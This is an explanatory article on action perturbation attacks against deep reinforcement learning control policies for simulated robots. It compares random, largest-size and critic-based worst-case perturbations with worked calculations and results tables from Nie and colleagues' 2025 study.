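# Action perturbation attacks in deep reinforcement learning: testing and training policies against random, largest-size and worst-case disturbances

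## How a perturbed action reaches the environment, and how robustness is measured

An action perturbation attack adds a small change to the action chosen by a trained control policy, and the environment responds to the altered action. The policy is usually a neural network that sets the motor commands of a robot or a vehicle. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning use these attacks to measure how much performance a policy loses when its commands are altered. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) compare four attacks: random noise, random changes of the largest allowed size, and two kinds of change that an attacker computes from a learned estimate of future reward.

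### Policies, returns and critics

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the current state, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. The policy is the rule that picks the action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase the total reward.

Walker2d, a standard test task in the physics simulator MuJoCo, illustrates these terms. The Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Walker2D*, describes a flat, two-legged robot with a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, joined by six hinges. An action is a list of six numbers between -1 and 1, one torque for each hinge. The policy sees a state of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the six joints, and nine velocities. The policy issues a new action every 0.008 seconds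 of simulated time, so a full episode of 1,000 steps lasts eight seconds.

At each step the robot earns 1 point for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus one thousandth of the sum of its squared torques. The episode ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres, or tilts more than one radian (about 57 degrees) either way. Even with all six motors at full torque, the torque penalty is only 0.006 points a step, so changing the torques has almost no direct effect on the reward. A disturbance lowers the reward mainly by slowing the robot or making it fall. A robot that falls at step 200 loses whatever it would have earned in the other 800 steps.

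The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. During training, later rewards usually count less because a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Nie and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead (0.8 seconds for the walker) keeps about 37 percent of its weight.

A Q-function gives the expected discounted return after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. It satisfies a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

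Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and E is the average over chance. A critic is a neural network that approximates Q. Training moves its estimate for each recorded step closer to the right-hand side of the equation. A trainer uses the critic to identify which actions to encourage, but an attacker can also use it to find the nearby action that would do the most harm.

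Nie and colleagues attacked policies from two standard training algorithms. One was PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In their robot-control experiments, the network outputs the mean of a bell curve for each motor, and the agent draws the torque from that curve, so the same state can lead to different actions. This randomness typically shrinks during training, according to OpenAI's guide *Proximal Policy Optimization*. PPO learns from experience gathered with the current policy, and it limits each update by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction of its previous value, usually 20 percent.

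*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3. A TD3 policy is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same action in the same state. The algorithm learns from stored past experience and trains two critics, using the lower of their estimates as the target because learned critics tend to overestimate. It updates the policy less often than the critics. TD3 training produces a Q-function, but PPO normally learns only the value of a state, averaged over the policy's own actions, so an attacker who wants to use a Q-function against a PPO policy has to train one first.

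### The action-adversarial decision process

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. Nie and colleagues add one component, an adversary ν, and call the result an action-adversarial Markov decision process. Each time step then runs as follows:

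1. The agent observes the state s, and its policy π picks an action a.
2. The adversary, which also observes s, picks a perturbation δ.
3. The environment receives a + δ, returns the reward for that altered action, and moves to the next state.

Every component of δ must lie between -ε and ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. If ε is 0.2 and the walker's policy outputs a torque of 0.5 at one thigh, the motor delivers between 0.3 and 0.7. The same limit applies at each of the other five hinges, and the adversary may change all six torques by the full 0.2 at once. A limit on the combined size of the perturbation would instead force the adversary to divide that total among the joints.

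In the formal definition, the adversary chooses δ from the state alone, but in the two critic-based attacks, the attacker computes δ after seeing the action. This makes no difference for a deterministic policy, because the state already determines the action. Against a PPO policy that samples its actions, the attacker has slightly more information than the formal adversary.

The aim of robust training in this model is a max-min problem:

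max over π, min over ν, of E[V(s₀; π, ν)], with every component of δ between -ε and ε

V(s₀; π, ν) is the expected discounted return from the starting state s₀ when the policy π acts and the adversary ν interferes. For each policy, the inner minimum gives the return under the adversary that hurts that policy most. The outer maximum selects the policy with the highest worst-case return. When ε is 0, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

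When the policy is fixed, the inner problem is itself a reinforcement learning task. The adversary's actions are the perturbations, its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the policy is part of its environment. In principle, an attacker could train a second agent to solve it. Nie and colleagues avoided this because such training needs many additional interactions with the environment. They used critic-based attacks instead, which approximate the solution with fewer interactions.

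The return over a whole episode is the right quantity for an attack to minimise because a small change to an action can have a delayed effect. A wrong torque changes the walker's next posture, which changes its next action, and so on, whereas misclassifying one image does not change the next image. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this compounding makes robust training difficult, because an attack of fixed strength tends to be either too destructive for the agent to learn anything or too mild to be useful.

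### Attacks on observations, training data and physics

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. An "observation-disruptor" falsifies the state or reward that the agent sees. An "action-disruptor" changes the agent's action before the environment executes it. An "environment-disruptor" changes the physics or the task itself.

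The distinction affects how much an attacker can achieve with a small change. If an attacker slightly falsifies the walker's tilt reading, the bound limits only the change to the reading, and the policy might respond with a torque far from the correct one. Under an action perturbation, the policy sees the true state and the executed torque stays within ε of the intended one. The policy then sees the consequences at the next step and can start to correct them. Most of the literature covers observation attacks. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, found relatively few attacks on the action space or the reward function.

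That survey also separates attacks during training from attacks on a finished policy. A training-time attacker corrupts the experience from which the agent learns. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a review of attacks that change the reward signal so that the agent adopts a policy that suits the attacker. Nie and colleagues cite a method by Liu and Lai that alters the agent's actions during training so that it learns a policy the attacker has chosen. The four tests considered here apply attacks after training, with the policy's weights fixed, and measure only how much return the policy still collects.

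Action perturbations can reproduce only some changes to the physics. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, train controllers against an adversary that applies external forces. They note that restricting an adversary to perturbing the action limits its influence by construction, but suits uncertainty about actions better than lasting changes in a system's dynamics. The walker, for example, has nine velocity coordinates, three for the torso's motion and six for the hinges, and its motors act only on the hinges. A gust of wind that pushes the torso backwards acts where there is no motor, so no change to the six torques reproduces it exactly.

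### Sources of perturbation, and what an attacker must know

According to Nie and colleagues, an executed action may differ from the chosen one because of control errors, the gap between simulator and reality, outside disturbances, or deliberate attacks. Gu and colleagues add malfunctions. For example, a motor may deliver less torque than commanded. If a simulator models friction badly, a command that was right in simulation can have a different effect on the real machine.

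In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) compare an occasional replacement of the whole action to a sudden push, and a perturbation added at every step to a constant interfering force. They point out that a robot heavier than its model behaves somewhat as if an adversary were pushing against its movements.

Of these sources, only a deliberate attacker has a reason to look for the most harmful δ, but the worst case also limits the damage the others can do. If the error from worn gears or poor calibration stays within ε, the expected return cannot fall below the worst return over all perturbations of that size. However, an attack that misses this minimum overestimates the worst-case return and can make a fragile policy look robust.

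The four attacks differ mainly in how much information they require.

| Attack | Perturbation δ | Must the attacker see the current state and action? | What the attacker must know about future return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Each component drawn uniformly between -ε and ε | No | Nothing |
| Biggest | Each component set to -ε or ε at random | No | Nothing |
| Min-Q | The δ with the lowest value under an ordinary critic | Yes | An ordinary critic for this policy |
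| Min-OA-Q | The δ with the lowest value under an adversary-aware critic | Yes | An adversary-aware critic for this policy and this ε |

An adversary-aware critic estimates the return the policy would get if the most harmful perturbations continued at every later step, whereas an ordinary critic estimates the return if the policy's later actions were carried out unchanged.

All four attacks require access to the channel that carries the action. The two critic-based attacks also require enough interaction with the task, in a simulator or on the real system, to train the critic. They do not require the policy's weights, because the search for δ follows the slope of the critic and the attacker only needs to see which action the policy gives in each state. These two attacks therefore fall between the "white-box" setting, in which the attacker can read the model's internals, and attacks that use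 no information about the policy.

### The design of the 2025 comparison

Nie and colleagues named seven tasks. Five are locomotion tasks in MuJoCo (Walker2d, Hopper, Humanoid, Ant and HalfCheetah), and two, Bipedal Walker and Lunar Lander, use the simpler physics engine Box2D. The robustness tables cover only Ant, Walker2d and Hopper for PPO, and those three plus HalfCheetah for TD3. The evidence on attacks therefore comes entirely from simulated robots that walk, hop or run, and an attacker can change between three torques (Hopper) and eight (Ant). All actions range from -1 to 1, so a given ε is the same share of the range in every task.

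For each algorithm, the comparison includes the standard version, a version trained with random action noise, and the robust version that Nie and colleagues propose. The PPO set also includes a variant with an ordinary critic instead of the adversary-aware one. The TD3 set adds a version of the new method with one component removed, and the two methods of Tessler and colleagues. For those two methods, each cell of the table gives only the higher of their scores. This favours the older methods, because the scores in a single table row may come from different policies.

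The researchers trained every method at least 10 times, each with a different random seed. The PPO table gives average episode returns with standard errors over 10 seeds and 100 episodes. The length of training is unclear because the main text gives 2 million steps for PPO in most environments, while the appendix lists 1 million as the default. The larger figure looks right for at least one PPO task, Ant, because the appendix describes a run there that needed 1.48 million steps to match ordinary PPO.

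Each policy ran under five conditions: no perturbation, which gives its nominal performance, and each of the four attacks. Readers need both the nominal return and the return under attack, because the share of its return that a policy keeps can be misleading on its own. For example, a walker that stood still for a whole episode would collect about 1,000 points for staying upright, and a mild disturbance might barely reduce that total. By that measure, the walker would look very robust without having learned to walk.

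A critic estimates future return under one policy, so a critic-based attack that uses another policy's critic may choose the wrong perturbation and be weak. Nie and colleagues therefore trained a new ordinary critic and a new adversary-aware critic for every policy they tested. This also meant that their own robust policies were not attacked only with the critics used to train them. The attacks are still inexact, because each critic is an approximation and a better one might lead to a more harmful δ.

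Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only continuous actions such as torques, not choices from a fixed set, and that it holds ε constant throughout an episode, although real disturbances can grow and fade.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) freezes each finished policy, trains a new adversary against it, and measures the policy's return against that adversary over 5 seeds on four MuJoCo tasks. During training, it also tests policies without an adversary by varying physical properties such as mass and friction.

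## Random noise and random perturbations of the largest size

Random and Biggest are the only two attacks that need no critic. The Random attack draws the perturbation of each torque uniformly between -ε and ε, while the Biggest attack chooses either -ε or ε at random. With ε = 0.2, a Random perturbation of the walker's six torques might be (0.07, -0.15, 0.02, 0.18, -0.04, -0.11), and a Biggest perturbation might be (0.2, -0.2, -0.2, 0.2, -0.2, 0.2). Both attacks draw a new perturbation at every time step.

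The allowed perturbations of six torques form a six-dimensional box. A Random perturbation is a point somewhere inside the box, and a Biggest perturbation is always one of its 64 corners. Random therefore measures how well a policy tolerates unstructured error, such as the small inaccuracies of a real motor. Biggest measures how well it copes when every motor is wrong by the full amount in a random direction. If a policy copes with Biggest but fails under an attack that computes its perturbation, the direction of the errors must be responsible, because the errors could not have been any larger.

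Random noise is a standard test in the field. Gu and colleagues include it in their benchmark because noise is common in sensors and mechanical hardware, and they offer both uniform noise and Gaussian noise (drawn from a bell curve). *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests with random noise because it imitates small, unpredictable errors and uses no information about the policy. That work added the noise to a driving policy's observations, not its actions. A rival method designed to resist adversarial perturbations still changed its driving commands by more than 0.2 in a few cases when the noise was random. A policy that passes the harder adversarial test may still fail the easier random one, so there is a case for reporting both.

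### Estimating the damage from slope and curvature

A short calculation shows how much worse Biggest should be than Random, and how far both fall short of the worst case. Near the chosen action a, a smooth Q-function is approximately

Q(s, a + δ) ≈ Q(s, a) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The gradient g contains the slope of Q in each component of the action. The matrix H contains the second derivatives, which describe how sharply Q curves. The term g·δ is the sum of each slope times the perturbation in that component.

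Under both attacks, each component of δ is as likely to be positive as negative, so g·δ averages to zero. In the curvature term, the off-diagonal entries of H multiply products of two independent components, which also average to zero, but the diagonal entries multiply squared components, whose average is the variance of a component. The average change in Q is therefore half that variance times the trace of H, which is the sum of its diagonal entries.

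A uniform draw between -ε and ε has variance ε²/3, and a coin toss between -ε and ε has variance ε². This gives:

- Random: average change = (ε²/6) · trace(H)
- Biggest: average change = (ε²/2) · trace(H)

Perturbations of the largest size should do three times as much damage on average as random noise. Near a good action, the trace is usually negative because moving away from the action in either direction lowers the return.

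An attacker who knows g can do much more damage by choosing the perturbation that minimizes the linear term. Every component of this perturbation has size ε and the opposite sign to its slope, so it is a single corner of the box. The resulting change is -ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used the same rule to alter images so that a neural network would misclassify them.

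Suppose a robot has six joints, ε is 0.2, every slope is 5, and H is diagonal with entries of -10, so the trace is -60. On average, Random lowers Q by 0.4 and Biggest lowers it by 1.2. The most harmful corner, with -0.2 at every joint, lowers Q by 7.2, of which 6 comes from the slopes and 1.2 from the curvature. This is six times the average loss under Biggest, and the difference comes entirely from choosing the signs.

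The effect of a single Biggest perturbation on Q varies widely around the average. In this example, Q changes by -7.2 at the worst corner and +4.8 at the opposite one, and 22 of the 64 corners raise Q. The chance that a random corner is the most harmful one is 1 in 64 here, 1 in 256 for Ant, which has eight torques, and 1 in 8 for Hopper, which has three.

Over a 1,000-step walk, Biggest would hit the most harmful corner about 16 times. These hits are usually isolated, and the perturbations just before and after them often push the other way. Averaged over ten steps (0.08 seconds for the walker), the perturbation at one joint has a standard deviation of 0.063 under Biggest and 0.037 under Random. An attacker who pushes the joint in the same direction for all ten steps averages 0.2. Because a leg has inertia, it responds mostly to the average, so a deliberate attack has a larger advantage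 when the harmful direction stays the same for several steps.

For a deterministic policy, the total loss in discounted return equals the discounted sum of the one-step losses at the states the perturbed robot visits. With γ = 0.99, a steady loss of 0.4 per step adds up to about 40, and a loss of 1.2 adds up to about 120. A walker that earns 4 points a step has a discounted return of about 400, so these would be losses of 10 and 30 percent. A steady loss of 7.2 would add up to 720, which is more than the walker's entire return, so the robot would fall before the total got that high.

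Slopes are not always as large as in the example. If a policy chose the action at the exact peak of Q inside the allowed range, every slope would be zero and only curvature would matter. With a diagonal H, all 64 corners would then be equally harmful, and Biggest would do as much damage in one step as any computed attack. Learned policies are rarely that exact. Slopes can also be large because the policy's action is already at the limit of the range and Q would keep rising beyond it.

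The approximation assumes that Q is smooth, but a walking robot's return is not entirely smooth, because feet hit the ground and the episode ends abruptly after a fall. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) avoided part of this difficulty in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* by studying the expected return when the next action is drawn from a bell curve centred on a. They proved that the derivative of this averaged Q with respect to the noise's covariance is exactly half its matrix of second derivatives. For small noise this gives the same formula, half the variance times the trace. Averaging rounds off kinks in Q, so the averaged function has a well-defined curvature even where Q does not. For larger noise, the curvature at a single point is not enough to predict the effect, because a policy may tolerate errors of 0.1 almost perfectly and fall over at 0.2.

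### Clipping at the action limits

A perturbation can push a command outside the range from -1 to 1. A common remedy is to clip the result, so that 1.15 becomes 1. Nie and colleagues' formula for the executed action, a + δ, does not include clipping, but real motors also have limits.

Trained policies often choose actions at those limits. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) recorded the actions of trained policies over 1,000 steps on simulated control tasks. The policies could choose any value in the range but mostly used the extremes, particularly on a walking robot, a four-legged robot and a finger that spins an object. Policies restricted to the two extreme values generally performed about as well. Control theory offers an explanation. If the reward doesn't penalize effort and the motion depends linearly on the command, the best command is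 usually full power in one direction or the other. Penalties on large actions weaken this tendency, but the penalty in Walker2d is tiny, so its policies may well favor the extremes too.

If a joint's command is already 1, clipping removes every positive perturbation. Biggest then changes the command by either -0.2 or 0, and Random has no effect half of the time. The noise is smaller, but its mean is no longer zero. It is -0.1 for Biggest and -0.05 for Random, so the slopes also contribute to the average damage.

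If all six joints in the earlier example are at 1, and Q still slopes upward there, the average loss rises from 1.2 to 3.6 under Biggest and from 0.4 to 1.7 under Random. This is because clipping removes the changes that would have helped the robot, so they no longer offset the harmful ones. The most harmful corner still causes a loss of 7.2, because all its changes point inward, so Biggest can come within a factor of two of the worst case when actions are at their limits.

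The order of clipping and perturbation matters for PPO because it samples actions from a Gaussian distribution, which has no limits. If torque is clipped to between -1 and 1, the attacker can change it by up to 0.2, and the policy samples a torque of 1.5, then adding the perturbation before clipping has no effect, and the motor receives 1. If clipping comes first, the attacker can lower the torque to 0.8. Two research groups using the same policy and the same ε could get different results just because they clip at different points. The usual TD3 policy does not have this problem, because its last layer keeps every output between -1 and 1.

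### Results for policies without noise training

Nie and colleagues list a perturbation strength of 0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. The table gives the average episode return for ordinary PPO and TD3, with the change from nominal performance in brackets.

| Algorithm and task | Nominal | Random | Biggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 2964 | 2429 (-18.0%) | 1876 (-36.7%) |
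| PPO, Walker2d | 4324 | 4283 (-0.9%) | 3992 (-7.7%) |
| PPO, Hopper | 3180 | 2916 (-8.3%) | 2713 (-14.7%) |
| TD3, Ant | 5548 | 5447 (-1.8%) | 4656 (-16.1%) |
| TD3, Walker2d | 3953 | 3925 (-0.7%) | 3581 (-9.4%) |
| TD3, Hopper | 3155 | 2145 (-32.0%) | 2134 (-32.4%) |
| TD3, HalfCheetah | 9745 | 8985 (-7.8%) | 7661 (-21.4%) |

Biggest reduced scores more than Random in every row, but the loss was rarely close to three times as large, even though the variance was tripled. The closest case was TD3 on HalfCheetah, which lost 2,084 points under Biggest and 760 under Random, a ratio of 2.7. HalfCheetah is also the task that best fits the assumption of a smooth Q, since an episode does not end when the robot tips over. On Hopper, TD3 lost almost the same amount under both attacks. Once the one-legged robot has fallen, it can lose few additional points, which may be why tripling the variance made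 so little difference.

Some of the ratios mean very little because they divide by very small losses. TD3 on Ant lost 101 points under Random, but the margin on its nominal score is ±815. PPO on Walker2d lost 41 points, with a standard error of more than 300 on each score. Both losses are consistent with zero, and dividing by them produces ratios of 8 or more.

Comparing noise of equal variance gives a better check on the formula. Random at ε = 0.35 has about the same variance as Biggest at ε = 0.2. In additional tests of TD3 on Walker2d, Biggest at 0.2 scored 3581, between the Random scores at 0.3 (3764) and 0.4 (3465), which is consistent with the formula.

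Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found ordinary PPO much more fragile. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each action and clipped the result to the allowed range. PPO's return fell from 4883 to 607 on Walker2d, from 4758 to 1469 on HalfCheetah, and from 3217 to 1467 on Hopper. Each figure is an average over five training runs, with 100 test episodes for each policy.

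This noise has the same variance as Biggest at ε = 0.2, yet the walker lost 88 percent of its return, against 8 percent in the experiment by Nie and colleagues. Part of the gap may come from the shape of the noise, because a few large errors can topple a robot that tolerates many moderate ones. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, and in about a quarter of all steps at least one of the six torques would be off by more than 0.4 before clipping.

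The policies themselves probably differ as well. Lee and Yoon also trained PPO with sharpness-aware minimization. At each update, this method finds the small change to the network's weights that would lower the return most, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and uses it to update the original ones. This steers training towards policies whose return stays high when the weights shift slightly. Although training included no action noise, the walker's return only fell from 5129 to 2033 under the same noise, which left it with more than three times the score of ordinary PPO. On HalfCheetah, the return fell from 6523 to 4949, a much smaller loss than ordinary PPO's.

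A simple navigation task in the same work suggests why. Ordinary PPO took the shortest route, through a narrow gap between two obstacles, where a slightly wrong move meant a collision. The other policy stayed farther from the obstacles. In terms of the expansion, Q in the narrow gap curves sharply downward on both sides of the chosen action. Two policies can earn similar nominal returns and have very different curvature around their actions, so a score under Random describes the particular policies tested more than it describes PPO or TD3 in general.

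Gu and colleagues tested PPO on HalfCheetah with Gaussian action noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 0.15. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell further when the policy had been trained without the noise.

### The noise already present in ordinary training

Ordinary TD3 is not trained in a noise-free way, and this complicates the Random test. When TD3 updates its critics, it needs an estimate of what happens after the recorded step. It takes the next state s′, asks the policy for an action there, adds noise ξ to that action, and computes the target

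y = r + γ · min over i = 1, 2, of Qᵢ′(s′, π′(s′) + ξ)

The primes on Q and π mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target stable. Fujimoto and colleagues draw ξ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 and clip it to ±0.5. They call this target policy smoothing. Its main purpose is to stop the policy from exploiting narrow peaks in the critic's estimate, which are often errors. If the estimate is high only at one precise action, the noise usually shifts the action away from that peak, which lowers the target.

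As a side effect, the critic learns the value of a policy whose later actions are noisy. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that such value estimates favour actions that resist perturbation. A walker close to losing its balance gets a lower estimate than a steadier one, because a noisy action at the next step could tip it over.

At ε = 0.2, a Random perturbation has a standard deviation of about 0.115 per torque, so TD3's smoothing noise has roughly three times the variance of Random and the same variance as Biggest. On Ant, where ε is 0.15, the smoothing noise has about five times the variance of Random. Nie and colleagues kept these smoothing settings as their defaults. TD3 also adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the actions it takes while gathering experience, so its stored data include the states that follow small errors.

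A good Random score for TD3 is therefore weak evidence that the policy can handle disturbances unlike those in training. The losses of 1.8 percent on Ant and 0.7 percent on Walker2d are about what one would expect from a policy that learned under larger noise, but on Hopper TD3 lost a third of its return despite the smoothing. The smoothing gives incomplete protection partly because it adds noise only to the next action in the target. When TD3 updates the policy, it evaluates the critic at the policy's exact action, so nothing directly penalises a sharp peak in the critic at the current step.

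When Fujimoto and colleagues trained TD3 without smoothing, the average return fell from 3305 to 2393 on Hopper, from 4565 to 4034 on Walker2d and from 9533 to 8988 on HalfCheetah, but it barely changed on Ant (4185 to 4155). These are nominal scores. Measuring how much smoothing contributes to robustness would require running the Random and Biggest attacks on policies trained with and without it.

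PPO also trains with noise, because it maximises the average return over actions sampled from a Gaussian policy. This expected return is the averaged Q that Nachum and colleagues analysed, evaluated at the Gaussian's mean. Early in training the Gaussian is wide, so PPO favours actions whose neighbours are also good. As the Gaussian narrows, this preference weakens, and the finished policy may settle on a sharper peak than it would have chosen earlier.

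### Training with added noise

The simplest defence is to apply the Random attack throughout training. Nie and colleagues trained both algorithms this way and called the results PPO-Noise and TD3-Noise. For PPO-Noise, they chose a noise strength between 0.05 and 0.20 to balance nominal performance against robustness. Robotics researchers often use this kind of training to prepare a simulated policy for a real machine.

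If the learner records only the action it chose, and not the noise, its critic learns the return averaged over the noise. This changes which actions look best. Suppose one action has a value of 100 at a sharp peak where the trace of H is -600, and another has a value of 99 on a broad hill where the trace is -60. Without noise, the first action is better. Random noise with ε = 0.2 lowers the first action's average value by 4 points to 96 and the second's by 0.4 to 98.6, so the policy moves to the broad hill.

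The next table gives every score for the noise-trained policies. The number in brackets is the difference from ordinary PPO or TD3 under the same condition. Min-Q and Min-OA-Q are the two attacks that compute their perturbation from a critic.

| Method and task | Nominal | Random | Biggest | Min-Q | Min-OA-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Noise, Ant | 2760 (-204) | 2387 (-42) | 1753 (-123) | 764 (+224) | 58 (+172) |
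| PPO-Noise, Walker2d | 4366 (+42) | 4393 (+110) | 4179 (+187) | 2621 (+110) | 899 (-420) |
| PPO-Noise, Hopper | 3108 (-72) | 2951 (+35) | 2668 (-45) | 2092 (+541) | 1773 (+300) |
| TD3-Noise, Ant | 5330 (-218) | 4766 (-681) | 4360 (-296) | 3283 (-152) | 2130 (+1411) |
| TD3-Noise, Walker2d | 3830 (-123) | 3790 (-135) | 3819 (+238) | 3189 (+1251) | 1064 (+324) |
| TD3-Noise, Hopper | 2887 (-268) | 2814 (+669) | 2519 (+385) | 1149 (+39) | 778 (+157) |
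| TD3-Noise, HalfCheetah | 11167 (+1422) | 10485 (+1500) | 8802 (+1141) | 6379 (+395) | 2902 (-39) |

The gains are uneven. Under Min-OA-Q, TD3 on Ant rose from 719 to 2130, while PPO on Walker2d fell from 1319 to 899. TD3's rise is about twice the combined margin of error of its two scores. PPO's fall is about the same size as its margin, so chance could explain it. Nie and colleagues describe PPO's improvement as limited and unstable, and TD3's as modest.

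Oddly, training with random noise helped less often against random noise than against the critic-based attacks. The noise-trained policy beat the ordinary one in four of seven cases under Random and four under Biggest, but in six under Min-Q and five under Min-OA-Q. This is partly because ordinary policies lose little under Random, which leaves little to recover. Noise training also lowered the nominal return in five of the seven cases, and on Walker2d that drop accounts for nearly all of TD3-Noise's deficit to ordinary TD3 under Random. The drop does not explain the result on Ant, where TD3-Noise lost 564 points from its own nominal score under Random and ordinary TD3 lost only 101, the opposite of what noise training should do.

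On Hopper, the method worked as intended for TD3. The nominal return dropped by 268 points, but the loss under Random shrank from 1,010 points to 73. HalfCheetah showed no such trade-off, because the noise-trained policy was better even without an attack. Gu and colleagues saw something similar on a safety-constrained version of Walker2d, where one of two algorithms performed better with disturbances during training than without them. They suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance can improve learning. Extra noise also makes the agent try more varied actions, which could have the same effect.

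The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of noise training. When a policy trained at ε = 0.05 is tested at 0.2, it faces sixteen times its training variance under Random and forty-eight times under Biggest. To match the variance of Biggest at 0.2, uniform training noise would need a strength of about 0.35, well above the range considered for PPO-Noise. The baseline also contains noise, as described above, so the table compares training with more noise to training with less.

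Even with the right variance, random noise is an inefficient way to prepare for a deliberate attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a network that recognises handwritten digits, using the same two distributions as Random and Biggest. Without a defence, the network misread 89.4 percent of images altered by an attacker. After training with uniform noise, the error was 90.4 percent, and training with randomly signed noise of the largest size reduced it only to 86.2 percent. Training on deliberately altered images cut it to 17.9 percent. They explain the failure with the linear term, because random noise is on average unrelated to the gradient and most noisy examples are therefore no harder than clean ones.

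*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) reports that, in control tasks, training against adversarial action perturbations of varying strength produced more robust policies than training with random perturbations.

Robots should nevertheless benefit more from noise training than image classifiers, because they have few motors. When all slopes are equal, the most harmful linear change is √n times the typical change at a random corner, where n is the number of components. That factor is 1.7 for Hopper, 2.4 for Walker2d and 2.8 for Ant, but 28 for an image of 784 pixels. Random perturbations in training therefore often point roughly in the harmful direction for a walker, but almost never for a digit classifier. This could be why noise training gave some of these robots real protection against critic-based attacks.

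## Min-Q: the most harmful perturbation for a single step

The Min-Q attack replaces the coin tosses of Biggest with a calculation. At every time step, the attacker observes the state s and the policy's action a, and looks for the perturbation that gives the lowest value under an ordinary critic:

δ = argmin Q(s, a + δ), with every component of δ between -ε and ε

The argmin is the δ that minimizes Q. The attacker adds it to the action and repeats the calculation in the next state. If Q is linear across the allowed box, the minimum is at the corner where each component of δ has the opposite sign to the gradient. Otherwise, it may be at another corner or inside the box, so the attacker has to search for it.

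*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of this attack, called the Myopic Action Space attack. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses the name MinQ for attacks that falsify the agent's observations to make it choose actions with low Q-values.

### Each attack planned as if it were the last

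Min-Q accounts for long-term consequences because an ordinary critic estimates the whole future return. A torque that makes the walker fall 50 steps later gets a low value, even if it does not reduce the immediate reward. However, the estimate leaves out the attacker's own later perturbations, so Min-Q chooses each perturbation as if no more would follow.

Lee and colleagues wrote this assumption into their objective, which adds the reward for the perturbed action at the current step to the rewards for unperturbed actions until the end of the episode. The objective therefore includes later rewards, although Wu and colleagues describe the attack as minimising immediate rewards.

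Sun and colleagues proved that minimising Q at every step can miss the strongest attack. Their proof uses a two-stage decision problem whose conditions are met by the following example. An agent first goes left or right with equal probability. On the left, it receives 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, so going left is worth 9. On the right, it receives 8 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 6, so going right is worth 7.8. The attacker can shift each probability by 0.3.

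A Min-Q attacker steers the agent to the right, where the expected reward is lower if no further attacks follow. But the attacker also interferes at the second stage, where attacks do more damage on the left. Under attack, the agent averages 6 on the left and 7.2 on the right. Steering the agent left would therefore have done more harm, giving it an expected reward of 6.24 instead of 6.96.

### Searching with projected gradient descent

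The critic is a neural network, so the attacker can compute the slope of its output with respect to each torque. This is the same kind of calculation that trains a network, except that it changes the input and leaves the weights alone. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses these slopes as follows:

1. Start with a perturbation δ, usually zero.
2. Compute the gradient of Q(s, a + δ) with respect to δ.
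3. Move each component of δ by a fixed step η in the direction that lowers Q.
4. Clip each component to the range from -ε to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K updates are complete.

As a formula, one update is:

δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ - η · sign(∇Q(s, a + δₖ)), -ε, ε)

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so the torque at a joint with a slope of 0.1 changes by as much as the torque at a joint with a slope of 5. With ε = 0.2 and K = 20, the step size ε/K is 0.01. If the slopes at the walker's first three joints are 4, -3 and 0.5, the first update changes their torques by -0.01, 0.01 and -0.01.

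Nie and colleagues print the update with a plus sign instead of a minus. As printed, it would increase the critic's value and find the perturbation that helps the agent most. A plus sign is correct in many attacks on image classifiers, where the attacker maximises the classifier's error, but here the attacker minimises a value. The paper's submission history lists only the July 2025 version, so there is no corrected formula. The mistake is probably only in the text, because Min-Q lowered returns far more than random perturbations did in the paper's experiments, and a search in the wrong direction would not have done that.

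During training, Nie and colleagues use 15 to 20 updates with η = ε/K. They use 30 updates for the Min-OA-Q attack on finished policies and give no separate number for Min-Q.

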